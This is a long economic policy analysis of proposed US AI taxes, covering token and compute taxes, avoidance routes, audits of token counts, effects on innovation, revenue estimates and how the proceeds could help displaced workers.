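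Taxing the whole $30 would avoid this problem but would tax spreadsheets as if they were AI. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, prefers a broad consumption tax, which would tax AI and spreadsheets at the same rate, so companies would gain nothing by relabelling. It would not slow automation or make AI companies pay more than anyone else. It would also be politically unpopular in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government.

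### Selling to a sister company

Large technology companies routinely shift revenue and profits through low-tax countries, as Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* points out. An AI developer could sell access to its models to a foreign sister company for $1 billion, and the sister company could resell it to customers for $6 billion. A 3% tax on the developer's receipts would then raise $30 million instead of $180 million.

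H.R. 10044 also taxes certain dealings between related companies, according to PRIA, and its token calculation uses market value instead of the price the companies chose. If the tokens were worth $5 billion, the tax under that calculation would be $100 million.

However, taxing internal sales can tax the same AI twice. If the law taxed both the internal sale at its $5 billion market value and the $6 billion sale to customers, the group would owe $330 million, or 5.5% of what its customers paid. Taxing only the $6 billion sale would be simpler, but the law would have to apply to the sister company wherever it was based, and the tax would miss AI that the group used for its own work.

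### One customer and two providers

Suppose a law firm in Ohio can buy the same AI service for $100,000 a year from an American or a Canadian provider. Congress introduces a 10% tax, and any provider that owes it passes the full amount on to customers. The effect on competition depends on whether the law taxes AI where the provider is based or where the customer is.

| Sale | Price if the US taxes providers based there | Price if the US taxes sales to customers there |
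|---|---|---|
| American provider to Ohio firm | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Canadian provider to Ohio firm | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| American provider to French firm | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| Canadian provider to French firm | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A provider-based tax gives both law firms a reason to buy from the Canadian provider. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objects in a post listed by The AI Daily Brief that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive. His objection applies to a provider-based tax, but a customer-based tax treats the two providers the same in each country.

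A 2.3% US tax on medical devices that began in 2013 covered imports and exempted exports. *Industry Cries Wolf on Health Reform's Medical Device Tax*, a post from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, argued that manufacturers would therefore have no reason to move production overseas. PRIA's summary of H.R. 10044 mentions neither an exemption for exports nor a special rule for foreign sellers.

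A customer-based tax is harder to collect, because the government has to get money from foreign companies that may have no American office. This is manageable with a few large developers but difficult with hundreds of small resellers. Countries with value-added taxes often solve the problem by making business customers report the tax on services they buy from abroad. Congress could do the same, but it would also need a rule for multinationals that sign their AI contracts through a foreign subsidiary, such as taxing them according to where their staff use the service.

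Companies could still import finished work instead of AI. An Ohio insurer could hire a call centre in the Philippines that relies on AI. The insurer would be buying customer service, which the tax does not cover. A tax on every imported service that used AI would be very hard to enforce. A general consumption tax on insurance would avoid the problem because it would be the same however the insurer answered its calls.

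Irwin and colleagues favour a customer-based tax partly because it would let countries without AI developers raise money from AI. The United States could threaten those countries as it has threatened countries with digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, and note that the European Union passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition.

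### Models that companies run themselves

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines receives no invoice for AI. H.R. 10044 would tax the company if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, but officials would first have to find out that it was using one. A cloud company's records would help them if the company rented its machines, but there might be no outside record if it owned them.

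Few companies would go to this trouble to avoid a small tax. A firm that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, which would not pay for an engineer to run the system. Large companies would gain the most, since a firm that spends $50 million would save $5 million by avoiding a 10% tax.

Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as a core unsolved problem. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that could report how companies use those chips. These measures would let governments see how firms use their own computers, including firms that do not use AI to replace anyone.

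A compute tax would reach these models without such detailed monitoring, but Albrecht doubts that lawmakers could define well what it covers. Companies could avoid a narrow definition by relabeling their computing, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor. At a rate of 2% or 3%, it may be cheaper to exempt small in-house users and accept the lost revenue.

### How officials could check token counts

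Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies responsible for checking what AI developers report. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the customer is training models or running them. The proposed audit has three stages, and the auditor moves to the next stage only when one fails.

The audit begins with a "black-box" check, in which the cloud company compares the developer's reported token count with its own logs without looking inside the model. The logs would have to record tokens while protecting users' privacy. A developer could still cheat by splitting the same text into tokens differently or by passing off one model as another. It could also leave out reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, which users and auditors often cannot see. Irwin and colleagues propose research into hidden marks in AI output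 and into secure areas of a processor that can certify what the processor ran.

If that check fails, officials tax a typical number of tokens instead, an idea borrowed from Norway's "norm" taxes. For example, a developer might report 500 tokens for each of a billion requests, when similar requests normally use 2,000. If the tokens sell for $10 per million and the tax is 10%, the developer would owe $2 million instead of $500,000. An independent commission would have to keep updating the averages for every type of model and language, and officials would still need to confirm which model had answered the requests. A developer whose requests really were short could pay too much, while one with unusually long requests could report the average and avoid tax on the rest.

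The last stage is a "white-box" audit, in which the developer shows outside auditors how its model generated the text. This should settle the count, but it could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues intend it as a last resort, yet acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so an audit today would have to start with the third.

Cloud companies may also be poor auditors. Google runs its own models on its own cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft earn money from selling other developers' models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that is both a cloud provider and a developer, so it would audit itself.

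Existing research helps only partly, because much of it is meant to protect customers from being overcharged. *CoIn* (2025) describes a system that lets a customer check a sample of a model's hidden reasoning for signs that the developer inflated the token count. A developer trying to reduce its tax would leave tokens out, and a sample of the reported tokens would not reveal the missing ones. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that verification creates overhead, which is a bigger problem for fast consumer services than for high-value uses. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, so the checks would apply where the overhead is the biggest problem.

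For most sales, though, invoices may be enough to verify token counts. A developer that bills a customer for 10 million tokens can't easily report only 5 million to the tax office, because the customer has a copy of the bill. Irwin and colleagues also define their tax as a percentage of the billed amount, which company accounts already record. Token audits would matter mainly for free services, flat subscriptions and a company's own use of AI, where nobody pays by the token.

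### Taxes and invention in the twentieth century

The best long-run evidence on taxes and innovation comes from American patents. *Taxation and Innovation in the 20th Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2018) compared state and federal tax rates with the work of inventors who patented since 1920. The study found that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions and affected where inventors worked, but did not change the average quality of inventions.

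*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that innovation in a state rises by 1.3% to 2.8% when the share of profit companies keep after tax rises by 1%. The equivalent for personal income taxes is 0.8% to 1.8%. Individual inventors respond only about half as strongly, because the state figures also include inventors who move.

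Applying this to an AI tax requires converting a tax on revenue into a share of profit. If a developer has a 30% profit margin and can't raise its prices, a 3% revenue tax takes a tenth of its profit. The table halves the corporate estimates because a developer couldn't avoid a federal tax by moving to another state.

| Tax on revenue | Share of profit taken | Implied fall in innovation |
|---|---|---|
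| 2% | 7% | 4% to 9% |
| 3% | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| 10% | 33% | 22% to 47% |

These figures are rough, and probably too high if customers bear most of the tax, because the developer then loses much less profit. They could be too low for a loss-making developer, which would owe a revenue tax but not the profit taxes in the study. Patents are also a poor measure of AI progress, and taking a third of a company's profit is too large a change to predict reliably from the study. Still, the calculation suggests that a 10% tax could do serious damage if developers had to absorb it.

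The medical device tax is closer in size and form to the proposed AI taxes. *Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance* (Lee, 2018) compared device makers with other high-tech companies between 2006 and 2015, and found that the 2.3% tax reduced the device makers' research spending, revenue, gross margins and earnings. The tax's treatment of imports and exports removed the reason to move abroad, but the findings still contradict the prediction in Off the Charts that the tax was unlikely to discourage innovation.

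The size of the effect is less clear. *Tax hurts investment in medical device research and development* (Hunt, 2018) reports that companies cut research by $34 million, without specifying whether this is a total or an average per company. *The Medical Device Excise Tax* (Gravelle and Lowry, 2015) gives a revenue forecast of $38 billion over ten years, or about $3.8 billion a year. A total cut of $34 million would be less than 1% of a year's tax, but an average cut of that size per company would be substantial. Other high-tech companies are also an imperfect comparison, because health reform changed the medical device market in other ways at the same time.

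### Training models, building products and using AI

A token tax would reduce what a developer could earn from a new model but, unlike a compute tax, would not raise the cost of training it. Albrecht suggests that training might even deserve a subsidy, because other companies learn from it and build on it, though he is sceptical of such arguments and doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. The tax system already subsidises research and development heavily, so a small AI tax would cancel only part of that support.

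Under a token tax, companies that build products with AI would pay more to experiment. The AI Daily Brief argues that businesses already limit AI to uses with an obvious return, and that the tax would further discourage the open-ended work that leads to new products. Large companies could negotiate discounts or run their own models, which would give them an advantage over start-ups. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small AI companies, but a start-up that bought tokens from a large developer could still pay the tax through a higher price.

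A percentage tax would rarely stop a company from running an experiment. If a start-up spent $50,000 on tokens to test an idea, a 3% tax would add $1,500 and a 10% tax $5,000, which is small compared with the salaries of the people running the test. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales between businesses, which would remove this cost but also exempt most of the AI use that Casar wants to tax.

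A bill in Congress, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), is meant to protect innovation by charging for AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly." Data-centre owners could pass the charge on to the companies that train and use models, so the difference between the two approaches may be smaller than this wording suggests.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that among ordinary firms, higher costs would discourage small businesses most from using AI. It considers AI important for raising US productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office projects at only 1.4% a year between 2025 and 2035. But the price of a given AI capability is falling by about 71% a year. At that rate, a 10% tax passed on to customers in full would set price declines back by only about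 four weeks. Zvi similarly argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax well below the cost of using AI would cause only a short delay.

A delay in adoption matters less than the tax's effect on how fast new models improve. If the tax reduced investment so much that prices fell by 69% a year instead of 71%, prices after five years would be about 40% higher than without the tax, before adding the tax itself. That would cost users much more than the tax on their bills, but there is no good estimate of whether a 3% tax would have such an effect.

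### Competition with other countries

ITIF argues that an American tax would send investment and innovation elsewhere without slowing AI worldwide. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that any excise tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness. These warnings apply most clearly to a tax on American chips, data centres or developers. Under a tax based on where customers are, a developer would owe the same amount on its American sales whether it trained its models in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

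American companies that use AI would still pay more than their foreign competitors, unless Congress exempted business use. The difference would be small for most of them, but a 10% tax would raise costs by more than 3% for a software company that spent a third of its budget on AI.

Casar answers the concern about China by rejecting "a race to the bottom" in which workers in both countries lose. This is a reason to accept some loss of competitiveness, but it is not evidence that the loss would be small. Exempting exports and taxing imports would do more to reassure critics.

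### Slowing or redirecting automation on purpose

Some supporters see slower adoption as partly a benefit. Casar calls it "a feature as much as a bug," because later layoffs would give workers more time to adapt. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when wages stagnated even though output per worker grew quickly. New jobs eventually appeared, but many people spent their working lives waiting for them.

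If AI prices kept falling by 71% a year, a tax of 2% to 10% would delay the fall by far less than a year. To delay it by a full year, a tax would have to raise prices by about 245%. Such a tax would also discourage the uses of AI that help workers or improve medical research. Irwin and colleagues would charge a token tax only once AI was transforming the economy, which would protect early innovation but could come too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

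A smaller tax could still change which jobs companies automate, and Casar wants the tax to offset the payroll tax that employers save by replacing people with AI. Gabriel Weinberg's proposed 10% charge is roughly equal to what employers pay in payroll taxes, according to The AI Daily Brief. But to spare AI that helps employees do their jobs, Congress would have to tax AI based on its effect on jobs, as H.R. 10044 tries to do for open-weight models. Employers would then have a strong reason to claim that every system helps employees rather than replaces them.

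## How much could an AI tax raise, and who would gain once it is spent?

A 3% tax on AI sales would probably raise less than $10 billion a year at 2026 spending levels. Paying a million displaced workers half of their former wages for a year would cost about $31 billion. Whether those workers end up better off depends at least as much on how the government spends the money as on who bears the tax.

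### What 3% and 10% would raise

The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI give a rough estimate of the tax base. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its annualised revenue (recent monthly sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $30 billion, and OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month. Together that is about $54 billion a year. This is a low figure because both companies were growing fast and other developers sell AI too, although it includes sales to customers outside the United States.

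The high figure is based on what firms told the Atlanta Fed they expected to spend on AI in 2026, an average of $2,068 per employee. If that average held for all of the roughly 135 million private-sector employees, American businesses would spend about $280 billion. Some of this would probably go to equipment and consultants, which a tax on AI sales might not cover.

| Taxable sales | Revenue at 3% | Revenue at 10% | Workers supported for a year at 3% | At 10% |
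|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.4 billion | 52,000 | 173,000 |
| $280 billion | $8.4 billion | $28 billion | 269,000 | 897,000 |

The last two columns assume that each worker used to earn $1,200 a week, roughly the median for full-time US employees, and receives half of that, or $31,200 a year.

The government would keep less than the table shows. Congress's forecasters usually assume that an excise tax reduces income and payroll tax receipts by roughly a quarter of what it raises, because the tax leaves less money for profits and wages. That would cut the highest figure from $28 billion to $21 billion, even if the tax didn't reduce AI use. After this adjustment, covering a million workers would require about $1.4 trillion of taxable sales a year at a 3% tax rate, or about $416 billion at 10%.

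Sponsors have published little to compare with these estimates. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much his three taxes would raise, and the announcement of H.R. 10044 from Rep. Greg Casar's office gives no figure. It quotes a supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, who expects the tax to raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. Sanders's office expects its plan to bring in $350 billion a year, but that money would come from owning half of the industry.

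Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that taxing AI directly ties "the solution to the problem," because revenue would grow as unemployment grew. The link is weaker than this suggests. Suppose an employer replaces a worker with an AI service that costs $30,000 a year, and supporting that worker also costs $30,000 a year. A 3% tax on the service would raise $900, or 3% of the cost of support. Even a 10% tax would raise only $3,000, so most of the money for displaced workers would have to come from taxing AI that has not displaced anyone.

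### Three households

Economists could assess Britain's 1997 tax separately from the jobs programme it funded, but finding out who ends up richer or poorer requires combining the effects of both. A displaced worker who loses $100 to a tax is still $900 better off if the tax pays for $1,000 of benefits for that worker.

Suppose three households together buy $10,000 of AI a year, directly or as part of other products. A shareholder buys $3,000, a professional who uses AI at work buys $6,000, and a displaced worker buys $1,000. The shareholder owns 85% of the AI companies, and the professional owns the other 15% through a pension. A 10% tax raises $1,000 a year, assuming nobody changes how much they buy.

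| Who bears the tax, and who receives the money | Shareholder | Professional | Displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear it, before any spending | −$300 | −$600 | −$100 |
| Customers bear it, displaced worker receives everything | −$300 | −$600 | +$900 |
| Customers bear it, everyone receives the same | +$33 | −$267 | +$233 |
| Owners bear it, before any spending | −$850 | −$150 | $0 |
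| Owners bear it, displaced worker receives everything | −$850 | −$150 | +$1,000 |
| Owners bear it, everyone receives the same | −$517 | +$183 | +$333 |

If all the money goes to the displaced worker, pass-through makes only a $100 difference to that household. It matters much more to the shareholder and the professional, because it determines which of them pays for most of the help. With equal payments and full pass-through, the shareholder gains slightly, although the tax is meant to fall on AI's owners. The displaced worker loses only if customers bear the tax and the government spends the money on something else.

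The numbers are invented, but the pattern of ownership is realistic. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate that US share ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42. Use of AI is less concentrated, but it rises with education, which is closely linked to income. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with no education beyond high school. Better-paid people therefore tend to buy more AI directly, but we can infer little from this about spending on products that companies use AI to provide, such as insurance or groceries, which poorer households buy too.

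### Which kinds of help reach displaced workers?

The same sum goes much further in some programmes than in others. These estimates use a former wage of $1,200 a week.

| Use of the money | Help per displaced worker | Annual cost for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pay cut, for people who take a job paying $10,000 less | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Benefits at 75% of pay for 26 weeks | $23,400 | $23 billion |
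| Half of former pay while retraining, plus a $10,000 course | $41,200 | $41 billion |
| Public job for 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, plus $20,000 for insurance, supervision and materials | $51,200 | $51 billion |

Divided equally among about 267 million American adults, $8.4 billion a year would come to $31 each. Larger payments would probably not make many people stop working. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites a trial in which $1,000 a month reduced the share of people working or looking for work by two to four percentage points. *Redistributive Policies* treats an equal payment as neutral for inequality unless the tax that funds it is redistributive, but this holds only if inequality is measured as the gap in dollars. If everyone received $1,000, someone on $100,000 would still have $80,000 more than someone on $20,000, but the ratio between their incomes would fall from 5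 to about 4.8.

Unemployment benefits are better targeted but miss many people. In a 2022 Labor Department survey, only about a quarter of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year had applied for them. Those who hadn't applied often thought they weren't eligible. Wyden's allowance for gig workers would help with this, but Kelly's higher benefits would not, and they would go to everyone who claims, however they lost their job. If 2 million people were claiming and their benefits rose from 40% of pay to 75%, this would cost about $44 billion more a year. At that rate, the $30 billion that Kelly's fund starts with would last about eight months.

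Wage insurance replaces part of the pay someone loses by taking a worse-paid job. A US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. They estimated that the programme paid for itself. Wage insurance is the cheapest option in the table and has strong evidence behind it, but it does nothing for people who can't find a job.

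Hyman also studied the wider import programme, which combined retraining with longer unemployment benefits. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who were and weren't admitted. Those admitted earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their advantage faded by the end. The result is encouraging for Wyden's Transition Wages, but retraining workers displaced by AI is harder because nobody knows which occupations will still need people. The import programme stopped accepting new workers in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

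Casar says that offering only retraining during mass unemployment would be like giving "swimming lessons on the Titanic," and calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic." He would rather follow the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Depression. A public job helps the person who gets it, but when David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes, they found that public job schemes generally did little for participants' later chances of ordinary work. According to PRIA, H.R. 10044 gives priority to permanent, full-time jobs, which partly avoids this problem but requires funding every year.

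A sovereign wealth fund is better at sharing gains than at replacing lost pay. Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, whether or not they had a job. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that its dividends did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part time. If Sanders's fund paid out $350 billion a year entirely in cash, each US resident would receive about $1,000 a year, which is less than one week's pay for a worker who used to earn $1,200 a week.

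### Tax rates that rise with unemployment

Casar's bill ties the tax rate to unemployment, while other proposals attach triggers to the spending.

- A 2025 Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would turn on extended benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its low.
- Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has proposed an automatic federal response if unemployment stays above 5.5% for two quarters in a row, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming*.
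- Wyden's bill would let people claim for 52 weeks, instead of up to 26, when unemployment reached 8.5%, as reported by Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

Suppose AI replaces enough clerical workers to raise unemployment from 4% to 4.6%, an increase of about a million people. That would trigger only the 2025 bill. An 8.5% threshold would be far too late to help these workers.

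All of these triggers also respond to ordinary recessions. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed at or above 5% until the end of 2015, so Casar's bill would have charged AI companies more than the minimum rate for over seven years. The triggers can also miss displacement, because a paralegal who becomes a cashier at half the pay isn't unemployed. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study effects such as lower pay and shorter hours, but those effects would not change the tax rate.

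The rate increases could also be very large. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people would need help, at a cost of $53 billion. To pay for that from a base of $280 billion, the rate would have to rise by about 25 percentage points, allowing for the usual loss of revenue from other taxes. Customers would use less AI at that price, so the rate would have to rise further.

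The Universal Service Fund, a precedent that Casar's article suggests, shows how this can happen. The fund subsidises telephone service for poorer households, and regulators reset its fee every quarter so that it brings in the amount the fund needs. The fee rose from below 6% of the phone revenue it covers in 2000 to above 35% in 2025, largely because that revenue shrank. Phone companies usually add the fee to their customers' bills.

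Raising the tax in a slump may increase total spending in the economy if shareholders bear it and unemployed people spend the proceeds. But if AI companies pass the tax on to customers, businesses face higher costs just when their sales are falling, and some may lay off more staff. It would be safer to keep the tax rate steady, let the benefits rise automatically, and have the Treasury lend the fund money during a slump. Kelly's fund would work partly like this, since its starting money would be repayable.

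### Reserving the money

Some supporters would collect the tax before deciding how to spend it. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, points out that nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest or when. He would put the revenue from his proposed 10% surcharge into a "lockbox" that Congress could use only for displaced workers. Three years of revenue at $21 billion a year would cover two million people for a year.

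A dedicated fund for displaced workers works only if the money is extra. Federal trust funds normally lend their surplus to the Treasury by holding government bonds. If Congress spends that money on something else, the government will have to tax or borrow later to repay the fund. Congress could also cut existing programmes for unemployed people as the new fund grew, so displaced workers would gain less than the law appeared to promise.

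Unless the law restricts how the revenue is used, governments can spend the money on other things. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay US states billions of dollars a year for the costs of smoking, with few limits on how the states could use it. States now spend only a few percent of their tobacco money on helping people quit or never start. Warren's aims for AI tax revenue would likewise spread it well beyond displaced workers, since according to Common Dreams they also include free education and stronger unemployment insurance.

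A strict earmark would tie the help people get to how much AI companies sell, but neither the number of people out of work nor the cost of helping them depends on those sales. The fund could be too large in a boom and too small in a slump.

### Countries that lose jobs but host no AI companies

The customer-based tax that Irwin and colleagues favour would help Britain or Brazil tax the AI that their own firms use, but it would do much less for a country whose workers serve foreign customers.

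Nearly 2 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services. Suppose an insurer in Ohio pays a Manila call centre $10 million a year and replaces it with a $3 million AI service. The customer is in the United States, and the developer probably is too, so a 3% tax would raise $90,000 there. The Philippines would have no AI sale to tax and would lose the tax on the call centre's wages and profits. The AI tax would help those workers only if the United States shared the revenue, which none of the bills in Congress would require.

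*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* looks at countries that buy AI from abroad. It simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods, with every payment counted as someone else's income. In the simulation, robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. The AI's foreign owner collects a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value the office sector produces, or about 13% of national output.

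| Policy | Tax revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

An ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing because local firms deduct the licence fee as a cost. A tax on AI revenue works better because the foreign owner can't avoid it by moving its servers. But if the owner can change where it books the fee, a combined set of taxes raises 5.3% of output instead of 7.6%.

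These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The taxes in the table have different rates, so their revenues aren't directly comparable. The tax on the fee raises 4% of output because the fee is 13% of output and the tax rate is 30%, but most tax treaties allow only much lower rates. Foreign ownership climbs so high because the model assumes the owner can use its income only to buy the country's assets. If the owner instead takes all of its income home as goods, its share falls to zero, but the country's economy ends up at least a quarter smaller. The revenues in the model are also far larger than an AI tax could raise today. In 2026, a 10% tax on $280 billion of AI spending would raise less than 0.1% of US output.

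For a country where AI's owners live, different taxes work better in the simulation. The licence fee stays in the country, where it makes wealth more unequal but can be taxed through a wealth tax. In both kinds of country, the simulated results also depend on whether the government pays the revenue out or saves it. Paying the revenue from the tax on the fee directly to residents reduces inequality the most but adds nothing to public savings, while saving the revenue from the AI tax leaves the government much richer.

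### Will models or machines stay scarce?

*Redistributive Policies* reaches a nearly opposite ranking for the long run. It uses equations instead of a simulation, and compares how each policy changes inequality as AI takes over more work. Giving everyone an equal, unsellable claim on company capital ranks first. Taxing capital, including chips and robots, and paying the money out as a basic income also reduces income inequality, but leaves ownership unchanged. Taxes on energy, land or consumption have weaker effects. A token tax may reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because so few people own AI companies, but it has no effect in the long run.

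Software can be copied onto any suitable machine, but someone has to build the machines. As AI models improve and multiply, chips and robots become scarce relative to software, and most of the income goes to their owners. Suppose the economy grows from $100 to $1,000 while AI software's share of income falls from 10% to 1%. Software income stays at $10, so a 10% tax on it still raises only $1.

The two papers disagree because each assumes that a different part of the industry will stay profitable. In the simulation, competition eliminates the profit on hardware, while the owner of the best model keeps charging more than it costs to provide the service. *Redistributive Policies* assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, and leaves out market power. If a few companies controlled the only good models, their income might not shrink as the paper's equations predict,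 and a tax on AI revenue could keep raising money.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. Nvidia's dominance and high margins suggest that hardware is scarce, while leading models quickly lose customers to newer ones, which suggests that no model stays scarce for long. But Anthropic has also earned high margins on inference, and many customers stay with proprietary models although similar open-weight ones cost far less. A token tax relies on model developers keeping those profits. A public fund that held shares in chip makers and data-centre companies as well as developers would have something to pay out in either case.
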